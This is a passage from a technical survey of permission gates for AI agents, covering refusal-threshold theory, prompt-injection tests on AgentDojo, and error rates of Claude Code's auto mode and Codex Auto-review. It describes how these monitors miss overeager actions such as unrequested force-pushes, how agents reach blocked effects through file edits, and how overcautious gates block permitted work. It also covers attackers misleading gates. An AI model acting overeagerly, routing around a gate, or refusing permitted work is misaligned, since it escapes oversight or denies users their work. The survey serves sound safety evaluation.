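Ray shows this with two systems in which an agent makes two proposals. The judge gives every proposal the same score, so the scores provide no information. The first proposal is harmful with probability q₁. The second proposal is always harmless in system A. In system B, it is harmful with probability q₂ if the gate refused the first proposal, and harmless if the gate allowed it.

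If no harm is acceptable, the gate must refuse the first proposal in both systems. In system A it can allow the second, so the expected number of false blocks is 1 − q₁. In system B it must refuse the second too, so the expected number is (1 − q₁) + (1 − q₂). With q₁ = 0.3 and q₂ = 0.4, the expected numbers are 0.7 and 1.3. Without a gate, the two systems behave identically and receive identical scores, so we could not tell which system the gate is in from any amount of data from ungated runs.

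The one-step rule needs an extra term for what happens next. Let Γ be the expected future cost after a refusal minus the expected future cost after allowing the action. The gate should refuse when

λp − w(1 − p) ≥ Γ, that is, when p ≥ (w + Γ)/(λ + w).

When Γ = 0, this is the earlier rule. In system B, a refusal leads to a second decision, whose expected loss is the smaller of λq₂ and w(1 − q₂). With λ = 99, w = 1 and q₂ = 0.4, this loss is 0.6, which raises the threshold for the first proposal from 1% to 1.6%. If allowing an action would lead to worse proposals later, Γ is negative and the gate should be stricter.

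#### Remembering earlier refusals

A second example from Ray shows why a gate should keep a record of what it has refused. The first proposal gets a high score 40% of the time and is then harmful with probability 0.8. Otherwise it gets a low score and is harmful with probability 0.2. If the gate refuses it, the agent makes one more proposal, which always appears to be harmful with probability 0.2. The actual probability is 0.6 if the refused proposal had a high score and 0.02 if it had a low one.

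One good policy refuses every first proposal, then refuses the retry only if the first score was high. It lets harm through in 1.2% of episodes and makes 0.72 false blocks per episode. Another allows low-scoring first proposals and refuses high-scoring ones along with their retries, which lets harm through in 12% of episodes and makes 0.24 false blocks per episode. To keep harm at 5%, the gate can use the first policy in about 65% of episodes and the second in the rest, making 0.55 false blocks per episode. At the same level of harm, a gate that uses only the current score and the step number makes 0.86, and one with fixed score thresholds makes 1.14. Using the first score to decide on the retry therefore roughly halves the number of false blocks compared with fixed thresholds.

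### 949 runs with and without a gate

To measure these effects in a working agent, Ray ran a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on AgentDojo's tasks, with an attacker's instructions planted in the material it read. There were 949 episodes in each of three conditions. The strict gate used a 3-billion-parameter judge with a threshold of 0.5, and the lighter gate used a 7-billion-parameter judge with a threshold of 0.7. Each cell gives the results with no gate, the lighter gate and the strict gate, in that order:

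| Area | Episodes | Successful attacks | Tasks completed | Calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 144 | 8.3% / 6.9% / 0% | 38.2% / 39.6% / 37.5% | 0% / 32% / 91% |
| Slack | 105 | 23.8% / 10.5% / 2.9% | 21.9% / 12.4% / 16.2% | 0% / 35% / 60% |
| Travel | 140 | 5.7% / 6.4% / 0.7% | 10.7% / 9.3% / 6.4% | 0% / 0% / 62% |
| Workspace | 560 | 0% / 0% / 0% | 26.4% / 26.4% / 16.3% | 0% / 3% / 85% |
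| All | 949 | 4.7% / 3.2% / 0.4% | 25.4% / 24.3% / 18.0% | 0% / 12% / 78% |

The strict gate stopped nearly all the attacks but blocked 78% of calls and reduced task success from 25.4% to 18.0%. The lighter gate blocked 12% of calls and reduced task success only slightly, but its overall effect on attacks was not statistically significant, and it clearly reduced them only in the Slack tasks. In the workspace tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate, so the strict gate cut task success there by nearly 40% for no benefit.

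Overall, the strict gate prevented 41 successful attacks but lost about 70 completed tasks. The gate is worthwhile if a successful attack does more harm than losing 1.7 tasks. But every episode in the test contained an attack. If only 1 episode in 1,000 did, and the gate lost tasks at the same rate in all of them, it would be worthwhile only if a successful attack did more harm than losing about 1,700 tasks.

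A judge that did well on single items helped little in live runs. Gemma 2 9B was Ray's reference judge on the static AgentDojo items, and no other judge was significantly better. As a gate for the banking tasks, it blocked 35% of calls and lowered task success from 41% to 33%, while successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 out of 144.

Ray also reran 389 of the episodes and compared them in pairs. In the comparison of runs with and without the strict gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without it and 5 only with it. For the lighter gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that refusals redirected the agent. That is plausible, but some of them may be ordinary variation between runs, since the same 389 episodes without a gate produced 45 successful attacks the first time and 38 the second.

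### When refusing does harm

The one-step rule assumes that refusing a harmful action does no damage. If every refusal does damage r, whether or not the action was harmful, the gate should refuse only when p ≥ (w + r)/(λ + w). With λ = 99 and w = 1, setting r = 49 raises the threshold from 1% to 50%, and the gate should never refuse if r exceeds 99. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* notes that the threshold needs a separate analysis when abstaining is risky.

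Pandya and colleagues' shopping agent is in this position. In one run, it starts with $469.89 of goods in the cart and a budget of $50, and it can remove only five items before checkout. If a guardrail merely blocks a poor choice of item, the agent loses one of its five chances to get under budget.

#### Retries and substitutes

A simple fallback is to explain the refusal and let the agent try again. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, the guardrail returns a brief reason and the agent proposes a revised action from the same state. This can allow the agent to complete the task, but each retry is another chance for the guardrail to underestimate the risk.

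In *AgentGuard* (2026), reviewers compared runs of a coding agent with and without 15 learned guardrails. The guardrails prevented abnormal actions in 129 runs, and in 100 of these the agent still completed all the harmless work. But the guardrails caused a loss of harmless work in 55 runs in total, and in 7 the agent did something abnormal that it hadn't done without them. According to the paper, the main remaining problem is getting the agent to continue safely after a refusal instead of abandoning work it could still do.

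A gate can also replace the refused action with a safer one. Ray proves that if each substitute is safe in the current state and loses at most a share ℓ of the original action's value, the value lost to false blocks falls to at most ℓ times what it was. If a gate refuses 20% of acceptable actions but its substitutes keep three-quarters of their value, the loss is the same as from a 5% false-block rate with no substitutes.

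#### Learning how to recover

ReGuard, the guardrail by Pandya and colleagues, uses its estimate of the smallest future safety margin both to decide when to intervene and to choose what to do instead. Suppose that steering straight ahead would leave a car 5 metres from an obstacle, and that no later steering could then prevent a collision. The estimate for steering straight is negative, so ReGuard takes over while there is still time to turn.

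The team tested ReGuard in simulated driving, with three Llama models of different sizes as drivers. For comparison, they trained a monitor in the style of Llama Guard that could only stop the car. This stop-only monitor had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended before the crash, and it completed no more trips than the unguarded models. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three drivers.

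Adding a recovery policy to the stop-only monitor didn't help much, even though that policy succeeded in 82% of runs when it drove the whole way. The monitor had learned to predict only whether the next action would cause a crash, so it triggered the recovery policy too late. A fallback therefore needs a monitor that can detect the last moment at which the fallback can still work.

In another test, a language model advised a simulated driver, who could ignore it. ReGuard raised the share of safe arrivals from 44.9% to 64.2%, intervening at 62% of the steps. With a driver who listened only to urgent warnings, the share rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. ReGuard's prompt included the correct steering direction, so this tested whether it could persuade the driver, not whether it could work out the direction.

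ReGuard also learns from a fixed definition of failure, such as a collision or an overspent budget. If a gate's definition of harm is uncertain, the safety of any substitute action is equally uncertain. Pandya and colleagues leave it to future work to build guardrails that can adapt to new definitions of failure.

### Asking a person

A question can resolve uncertainty about what the user wants, which no recovery policy can do. Let a be the loss from asking a question, and suppose at first that the user always answers correctly. Asking then has the lowest expected loss whenever a is below both λp and w(1 − p). With λ = 99, w = 1 and a = 0.2, the gate should ask whenever the probability of harm is between 0.2% and 80%.

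Now suppose the person approves half of all harmful proposals out of habit. The expected loss from asking becomes a + 0.5λp, and asking is the best option only when p is between about 0.4% and 1.6%, a narrower range than before. Above 1.6%, refusing outright has a lower expected loss. Habitual approval also probably becomes more common as questions become more frequent, so a gate that asks more often can let more harmful actions through. Claude Code's users approved more than 90% of its prompts, although that alone doesn't show how many approvals were mistakes.

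#### KnowNo

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, an early system for deciding when to ask. For example, a person might tell a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. A language model lists four possible next steps, adds "an option not listed here", and gives each a probability. The system keeps the options above a threshold set by conformal prediction. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

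The threshold is calibrated on 400 labelled examples to keep the correct option in the set with a chosen probability, say 75%. When the correct option is in the set, either it is the only option or the person picks it, so the robot succeeds at least 75% of the time. For multi-step tasks, KnowNo calibrates on the step where the correct option had its lowest probability, much as Ray's episode calibration uses the lowest-scoring harmful action.

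A robot arm sorting toy food completed 74% of tasks against a target of 75%, compared with 38% without help. But it asked for help on 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. In a kitchen task planned with GPT-3.5, a weaker model for this purpose, KnowNo still met its target but asked for help 86% of the time instead of 67%. A weaker model therefore leads to more questions here, just as a poor score leads to more refusals under a conformal threshold.

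The proof assumes that the person helps faithfully, which Ren and colleagues list as a limitation. The guarantee fails if the person picks the first option without reading. Choosing between two bowls may be harder to do by reflex than clicking "approve", but the experiments didn't test this.

#### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

In Cohen and Hutter's design, the mentor chooses the action instead of approving one. To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent randomly draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor from its beliefs, then calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero.

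The design protects against harms that nobody has defined. For any event that has never happened and is simple enough to describe, such as the deletion of a production database, the agent's list contains a hypothesis that matches the truth until the event occurs and predicts zero reward forever after. Until then, the data fit this hypothesis as well as they fit the truth. If it is among the hypotheses the agent considers, any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or asks.

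Let s be the share of the posterior that the agent's hypotheses cover, w₀ the prior weight of the truth, and c the weight of the zero-reward hypothesis relative to the truth. The probability that the agent ever causes the event before a mentor has done so is at most

(1 − s)/(c w₀).

With w₀ = 0.1 and c = 0.01, a limit of 5% requires s to be at least 99.995%. The proof doesn't depend on the event being bad, so the agent is equally reluctant to be the first to do something harmless and relies on the mentor to set a precedent.

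Cohen and Hutter show that an agent with this caution can do more than imitate its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5, and the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time. But they give no limit on how many questions the agent asks before it becomes independent.

### How many questions are enough

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, assume that similar situations call for similar actions. Under this assumption, using the mentor's choice from situation x' in situation x raises the probability of catastrophe by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers, so it never has to observe harm. This removes one of the main obstacles to safe exploration with tools.

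The assumption isn't enough by itself. Suppose situations are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, and the line is divided into 10,000 sections. Each section has its own correct action out of two, and the agent can't learn anything about one section from an answer about another. With L = 1, a wrong choice adds an average risk of only 0.0025%. But if the agent asks the mentor 1,000 questions in a million steps, it has to guess in at least nine-tenths of the sections and makes about 450,000 mistakes. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about 1 in 77,000, even though the mentor would never cause one. Plaut and colleagues prove in general that any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

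The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that is simple enough to learn. The agent asks the mentor at random now and then to learn the pattern. It also asks whenever it is about to take an action that the mentor has never chosen in a similar enough situation. Learning the pattern limits the number of mistakes, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the damage from each. As the run gets longer, the agent's total added risk of catastrophe relative to the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks both tend to zero.

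The number of questions depends heavily on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. For a run of T steps, it grows roughly as T to the power (4n + 1)/(4n + 2). A later analysis by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, lowers the exponent to (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Leaving out constants and logarithms, a million steps then require:

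| Dimensions | Questions, 2024 bound | Questions, 2025 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 251,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 534,000 |

With ten dimensions, the newer bound allows the agent to ask questions on more than 10% of steps until about 10²² steps have passed. In Pandya and colleagues' driving task, the small language model encodes each text description with about 379,000 coordinates. The situations that occur may vary in far fewer ways, so real performance could be much better than the bound. Still, the theory gives no reason to expect that a coding agent would ask few questions.

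These results also measure the agent against its mentor, so an agent whose mentor approves actions by habit can match the mentor and still do a great deal of harm. The agent also needs a measure of distance that separates a safe deletion from a disastrous one. Plaut and colleagues argue that the agent only has to detect unfamiliar situations, which is easier than building a complete representation, but they accept that even this is far from trivial.

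### Whether any result limits overcaution

The main theorem of Plaut and colleagues (2025) is the closest result to a limit on overcaution. It covers total reward as well as catastrophe, in settings where some mistakes are permanent. The agent and the mentor start in the same state but follow separate paths, so opportunities the agent has missed count against it. Under the theorem, the agent's total shortfall relative to the mentor and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than the number of steps. An agent that refused to do anything useful would fall behind a productive mentor at every step, which the theorem rules out. Earlier results of this kind required a finite number of situations.

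This limit applies to an agent that learns to act from a mentor. It doesn't carry over directly to a gate that can only allow or refuse another agent's proposals. For such a gate, the frontier gives the lowest possible false-block rate at each miss rate, but the Bayesian bound doesn't prevent the actual false-block rate from being much higher. In the bandit experiment, a low plausibility cut-off made the gate refuse almost everything.

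*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* calculates how much caution is enough. Its overseer gives each action a warning score, and the system subtracts a multiple of that score from the action's usefulness before comparing it with a harmless baseline. Let B be the largest advantage in usefulness that any action has over the baseline, and κ the lowest warning score of any harmful action. A multiplier of B/κ is enough to make every harmful action lose to the baseline or tie with it, and the baseline wins ties.

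Suppose B is 10. If κ is 2, a multiplier of 5 is enough, and a harmless action with a warning score of 0.1 loses 0.5. If the overseer is worse and κ is 0.5, the multiplier has to be 20, and the same action loses 2. An action that was 1.5 better than the baseline would go ahead in the first case but not in the second. The formula shows how the necessary caution depends on the overseer's quality, but not how many harmless actions it will stop. Using the formula also requires knowing κ, which depends on the warning score of the least suspicious harmful action.

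A gate's owner can get a guarantee on the false-block rate by applying the conformal rule to acceptable actions instead of harmful ones. The rule finds the strictest threshold that keeps the expected false-block rate within a chosen limit, and labelled acceptable actions are usually plentiful. If this threshold is no higher than the one calibrated on harmful actions, any threshold between the two meets both limits. If it is higher, no threshold on that score is guaranteed to meet both, and the owner has to relax a limit, collect more labels or find a better judge. Both guarantees require new actions to resemble the labelled ones, and refusals can change which actions are proposed next.

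## What gates for coding and tool-using agents catch and miss

Anthropic and OpenAI have published error rates for the gates in their coding agents, and outside researchers have begun to test such gates. Neither company's gate computes a harm posterior or has a certified threshold, so only testing can show how often it makes mistakes.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's gate, auto mode, began as a research preview in March 2026 and became available to all users in July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic made it the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans in August, and announced in October that it would also become the default in most Claude apps on those plans. Auto mode is the starting mode for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor from version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The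 *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) specifies that this is true on every plan.

Each action goes through these steps until one of them settles the matter:

1. **Exact rules.** Users and administrators can write rules that always allow, always refuse or always ask about certain actions. Auto mode ignores allow rules that are broad enough to run any code, such as one that allows every Python command.
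2. **Automatic approval.** Reading files and editing those in the working folder need no further check, with exceptions such as edits to certain protected files.
3. **The classifier.** This is the two-stage model described earlier, with a fast check that leans towards blocking and a reasoning check on whatever the fast one flags.

After a refusal, the agent looks for another way to proceed. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The March version ended the run if nobody was there to ask. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a later version in which the agent keeps working without the refused action.

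The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they couldn't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the results because attackers can plant instructions in them. Including both made the classifier worse at judging overeager actions. When it received only the commands, it missed the fewest overeager actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

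Because the classifier doesn't see results, it sometimes lacks a fact it needs. If an agent tries to delete a folder whose name came from an earlier command's output, the classifier can't tell which folder that is. The default rules therefore block the deletion until the agent writes out the exact path or the user names it. This adds little work, because the agent can usually supply the missing fact in one step.

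Users can also set limits in conversation, for example by writing "don't push". The classifier blocks matching actions, but it finds the limit by rereading the conversation each time, so the limit can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long session. Anthropic recommends an exact refusal rule for a "hard guarantee".

### The first published error rates

In March 2026, Anthropic reported these results:

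| | False blocks, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning check removes about 95% of the false blocks, but for every 100 overeager actions, it lets through about 10 that the fast check would have stopped. If 1 action in 1,000 is overeager, the reasoning check prevents about 8,100 false blocks and adds about 10 misses in 100,000 actions. It is therefore worth using unless a miss is more than about 780 times as bad as a false block. It seems worth using for most coding work, but perhaps not for an agent with access to a production database.

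A false-block rate of 0.4% per action adds up over a long session. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in 200 checked actions is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55%. The agent can usually recover from a false block by trying something else. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions included a refusal of some kind. False blocks alone would produce that figure if each session had about 26 checked actions.

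The 17% miss rate is much less certain. If the gate missed nine of the 52 actions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also used this set to tune the fast check, so the gate may do worse on new cases. The set includes only actions that an employee refused or that were flagged later, and harmful actions that nobody noticed could be harder to catch.

### Seeing the danger but misjudging consent

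In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes), and the agent force-pushes, overwriting the branch's history on the server. The user never mentioned force-pushing, but the classifier treats the request as permission. It can also wrongly treat the user's earlier approval of a similar action as covering the new one. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

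These errors are about what counts as harm, not what the action will do. In the branch example, the equivalent mistake would be to settle on hypothesis A and forget B.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode on this kind of uncertainty. They wrote 128 requests for server and deployment work in which the goal was clear but the target, extent or risk was not, and judged 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81% of the harmful ones (95% confidence interval: 74% to 87%).

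Part of the problem was that 93 of the 253 actions were file edits inside the project, which skip the classifier. When the usual command was unavailable, agents often got the same effect by editing a file. Anthropic exempts these edits because users can review them through version control, but review doesn't help if an edit takes effect before anyone looks at it.

The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions that reached it. It blocked 29.7% of the harmful ones and 31.9% of the harmless ones, so its verdicts barely distinguished between them.

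Ji and colleagues chose deliberately ambiguous cases, and they don't regard their result as contradicting Anthropic's 17%. They also tested an early version, and Anthropic has since moved the classifier to a newer model, added many default rules and given it more information about the repository. But most edits inside the project still skip the classifier.

### Auto mode compared with people

A gate that misses 17% of overeager actions may still be better than the person it replaces. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto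 mode's block rate stayed the same.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the gate missed. Requiring approval from both the gate and the tester would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. People who approve commands by habit therefore add little as a second check behind this gate.

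The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most developers. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas the gate's known weakness is judging whether the user has consented to an action. The reported results include no false-block rate for these sessions. Anthropic describes auto mode as arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

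#### How carefully people approve actions

Few people seem to review that carefully. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. People may pay more attention to an occasional question about a whole plan than to frequent small ones. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that 130 of 203 surveyed developers (64%) often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing code carefully therefore doesn't seem to make developers review actions closely.

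*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who repeatedly review pull requests from coding agents. Among those who had reviewed more than one agent's work, approval rates rose by about 9 to 10 percentage points for each of three agents. The similar increases suggest that the reviewers changed, but all three agents may also have improved, and the data were too limited to separate the two explanations.

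#### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model separately scored how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Lim and Neo's audits similarly use separate scores for how far an agent exceeded its permission and for the consequences.

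This supports auto mode less strongly than the experiment does, because it covers only flagged sessions. Suppose 24 of every 100,000 sessions in each mode contain serious harm, and the safety systems flag all 24, but they flag 381 sessions in total in manual mode and 1,000 in auto mode. The rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would then be 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes were equally safe. Users also choose their mode, and they may choose differently for risky work.

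### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex relies more heavily on its sandbox. The agent can normally read files, edit those in permitted folders and run local commands without review. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a separate agent reviews a request only when the main agent asks to cross the sandbox boundary, for example to use the network or edit a file outside the permitted folders.

The reviewer has more evidence than Claude Code's classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's visible updates, tool calls and tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does. The extra material can provide a missing fact, but it also gives a persuasive agent or a planted instruction more opportunity to influence the decision.

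When the reviewer refuses an action, it gives a reason. The agent must then find a materially safer way to proceed or ask the user, and it may not use a workaround to get the same result. Codex stops the agent's turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can approve one retry of the exact action that was refused, but the reviewer can still refuse it if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

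Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that OpenAI's own users had approved. The remaining 0.9% probably overestimates the false-block rate, because users who approve by habit may have accepted some requests that deserved refusal. The reviewer also refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. In internal use, the agent found an acceptable solution after more than half of refusals.

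Auto-review refuses 0.9% of the actions it reviews, but it interrupts the agent less often than that because most actions stay in the sandbox and need no review. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, 7.2% needed review. At that rate, a run of 200 actions would include about 14 reviews and have about a 12% chance of at least one refusal.

Without review, however, the sandbox can't protect files the agent is allowed to change. In Qu and colleagues' tidying scenario, an agent could delete the only copy of the production passwords without leaving the sandbox, and the reviewer would never see the command. In Claude Code, a shell command that deleted the file would normally go to the classifier.

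### Why the companies' figures cannot be ranked

Auto-review missed 9.7% of overeager actions and auto mode missed 17%, but these rates aren't comparable because each company tested its own product on its own data. OpenAI used synthetic overeager actions, while Anthropic used ones from real sessions. The false-block rates aren't comparable either, since OpenAI measured only requests to leave the sandbox.

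The closest to a direct comparison is a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which attackers' instructions appeared in material that the agents read. With no gate, the attacks' success rates were 0.09% on average for three Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With auto mode, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of the Claude models. With Auto-review, 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the difference between these gated results therefore came from the agents, not the gates. Auto-review prevented about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, whereas almost no attacks would have succeeded without auto mode. OpenAI has updated Auto-review since the test.

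### Changing only the permission

A gate can score well on many benchmarks by refusing everything that looks dangerous. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by keeping the action the same and changing only the evidence that somebody authorised it. For example, a refund is acceptable while an employee has permission to issue it, but not after a manager withdraws that permission.

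One test set has 50 scenarios, each with two contexts that permit the action and two that forbid it. Three security experts labelled the 200 contexts independently and agreed unanimously on 186. Eight guardrail set-ups were tested on 160 of these contexts, but auto mode and Auto-review were not among them. Two set-ups, based on Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS Safeguard, got every case right. Qwen3Guard, which judges whether content is harmful, approved 72 of the 80 forbidden actions.

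A larger test used 1,215 access requests from public examples of formal policies, where software could compute the correct answers:

| Reviewer | Forbidden requests approved, of 448 | Permitted requests not approved, of 767 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 261 (58%) | 111 (14%) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 (0.2%) | 10 (1.3%) |
| Safeguard | 12 (2.7%) | 179 (23%) |
| Qwen3.5-27B and Safeguard must both approve | 0 | 181 (24%) |

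Adding Safeguard to the larger Qwen model prevented one wrong approval but blocked 171 more permitted requests. This is worthwhile only if a wrong approval is more than 171 times as bad as a false block.

Jing and colleagues also found that a refusal doesn't always reflect a judgement, so a gate can have a low miss rate because it is broken. When they asked Qwen3.5-9B for a detailed structured answer, one run allowed none of the 80 forbidden actions. But the software blocked 58 of them because it couldn't read the model's answer, and only 10 of the 80 permitted actions went ahead. After the team forced the answers into a valid format, 71 permitted actions went ahead and the model still allowed no forbidden ones.

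The best models' near-perfect scores suggest that they can apply clearly written permissions well. Auto mode did much worse on Ji and colleagues' ambiguous requests. The two tests used different models and tasks, but the contrast fits Anthropic's own finding that vague consent causes most of the misses.

#### Changing the action instead

*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode and four research systems on AgentDojo tasks, keeping the user's request the same and varying the action. The tests included actions that an agent had never proposed. An ordinary attack test can miss a gate's weakness if the agent doesn't try the dangerous action.

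In one task, a user asks the agent to adjust the rent payment after reading a notice from the landlord, and the correct new amount is 1,200. Auto mode allowed that amount and refused payments of 0 and 0.01. With the same underlying model, the system Progent allowed all three, while CaMeL refused all three, which would have kept the agent from finishing the task.

The study gives each gate a leakage score:

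leakage = total weight of unneeded actions allowed / total weight of all unneeded actions

The weight is 1 for a harmless read and 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or other people. If a test includes nine unneeded reads and one unneeded payment, their total weight is 36. A gate that allows only the reads has a leakage of 9/36, or 25%, and one that allows only the payment has a leakage of 27/36, or 75%. Two of the systems differed by less than 0.9 percentage points in leakage but by 37 percentage points in tasks completed, so one gate can be much less useful than another without being noticeably safer.

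Leakage counts unneeded actions that may be harmless, so it isn't quite a miss rate. For example, it includes checking the account balance during the rent task, which few users would mind. The researchers also had to tell the agent which action to propose. When they did this in the user's message, auto mode allowed every action, presumably because it treated the message as the user's permission.

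### OSGuard and complete tasks

A guardrail that classifies single actions accurately doesn't necessarily make complete tasks safer. *OSGuard* tests guardrails on both single actions and complete tasks, using agents that operate a computer through its screen. For the single-action test, people labelled 324 proposed actions as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. The best guardrail, based on Gemini 3 Pro Preview, labelled 79.9% of them correctly.

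For the complete tasks, the researchers left the user's request unchanged but altered the computer so that an easy shortcut would do damage. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, and the browser also contains unrelated history that should stay. Guardrails did much worse on actions from tasks like this. None labelled more than 57% correctly, and the best F1 score, averaged over the three labels, was 0.48, compared with 0.80 on the full set.

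The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, could complete the original version of every task. With the altered versions, the results were:

| | Completed safely | Completed with damage | Stopped after refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 28 of 45 | 17 of 45 | – |
| Best guardrail | 28 of 45 | 15 of 45 | 2 of 45 |

The guardrail made one damaging run safe and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had been safe without it. Newer models might do better, and 45 tasks are too few to measure a small improvement. But the result shows how a gate can miss the same things as the agent. If neither detects that the browser contains other history, the gate will approve the agent's mistake.

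### What the products share with methods that have guarantees

Neither company claims a guarantee. OpenAI describes Auto-review as "not a deterministic security guarantee", and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Red-teaming has shown that attackers can mislead both gates into approving actions they should refuse.

Even so, parts of both products resemble the methods in earlier sections:

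| Part of the product | What it resembles | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rules and sandbox limits | Symbolic guardrails | A proof that the rules match what people want |
| Actions that need no review | SafeOpt's initial safe set | Confidence bounds and a rule for safely adding actions |
| The classifier or reviewer | A language-model judge | A calibrated probability of harm and a plausible set |
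| Stopping after repeated refusals | Asking a mentor | A measure of uncertainty that decides when to ask |
| Telling the agent to find a safer way | ReGuard's recovery policy | An estimate of whether a safe way still exists |

A conformal threshold would probably be the easiest way to add a guarantee, because it doesn't require a complete list of hypotheses. The gate would need to produce a graded score instead of a yes-or-no answer, and its developer would need a set of harmful actions that weren't used to tune it. Anthropic's 52 harmful actions would be too few to certify a miss rate of at most 1%, even if they had been kept out of tuning. The guarantee would cover only actions that reach the classifier or reviewer, not edits inside the project or commands inside the sandbox.

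Both products let users overrule a refusal, and these decisions could provide some of the labels that are otherwise missing for refused actions. But an override shows only that someone approved the action, and the experiment with testers suggests that people often approve dangerous commands.
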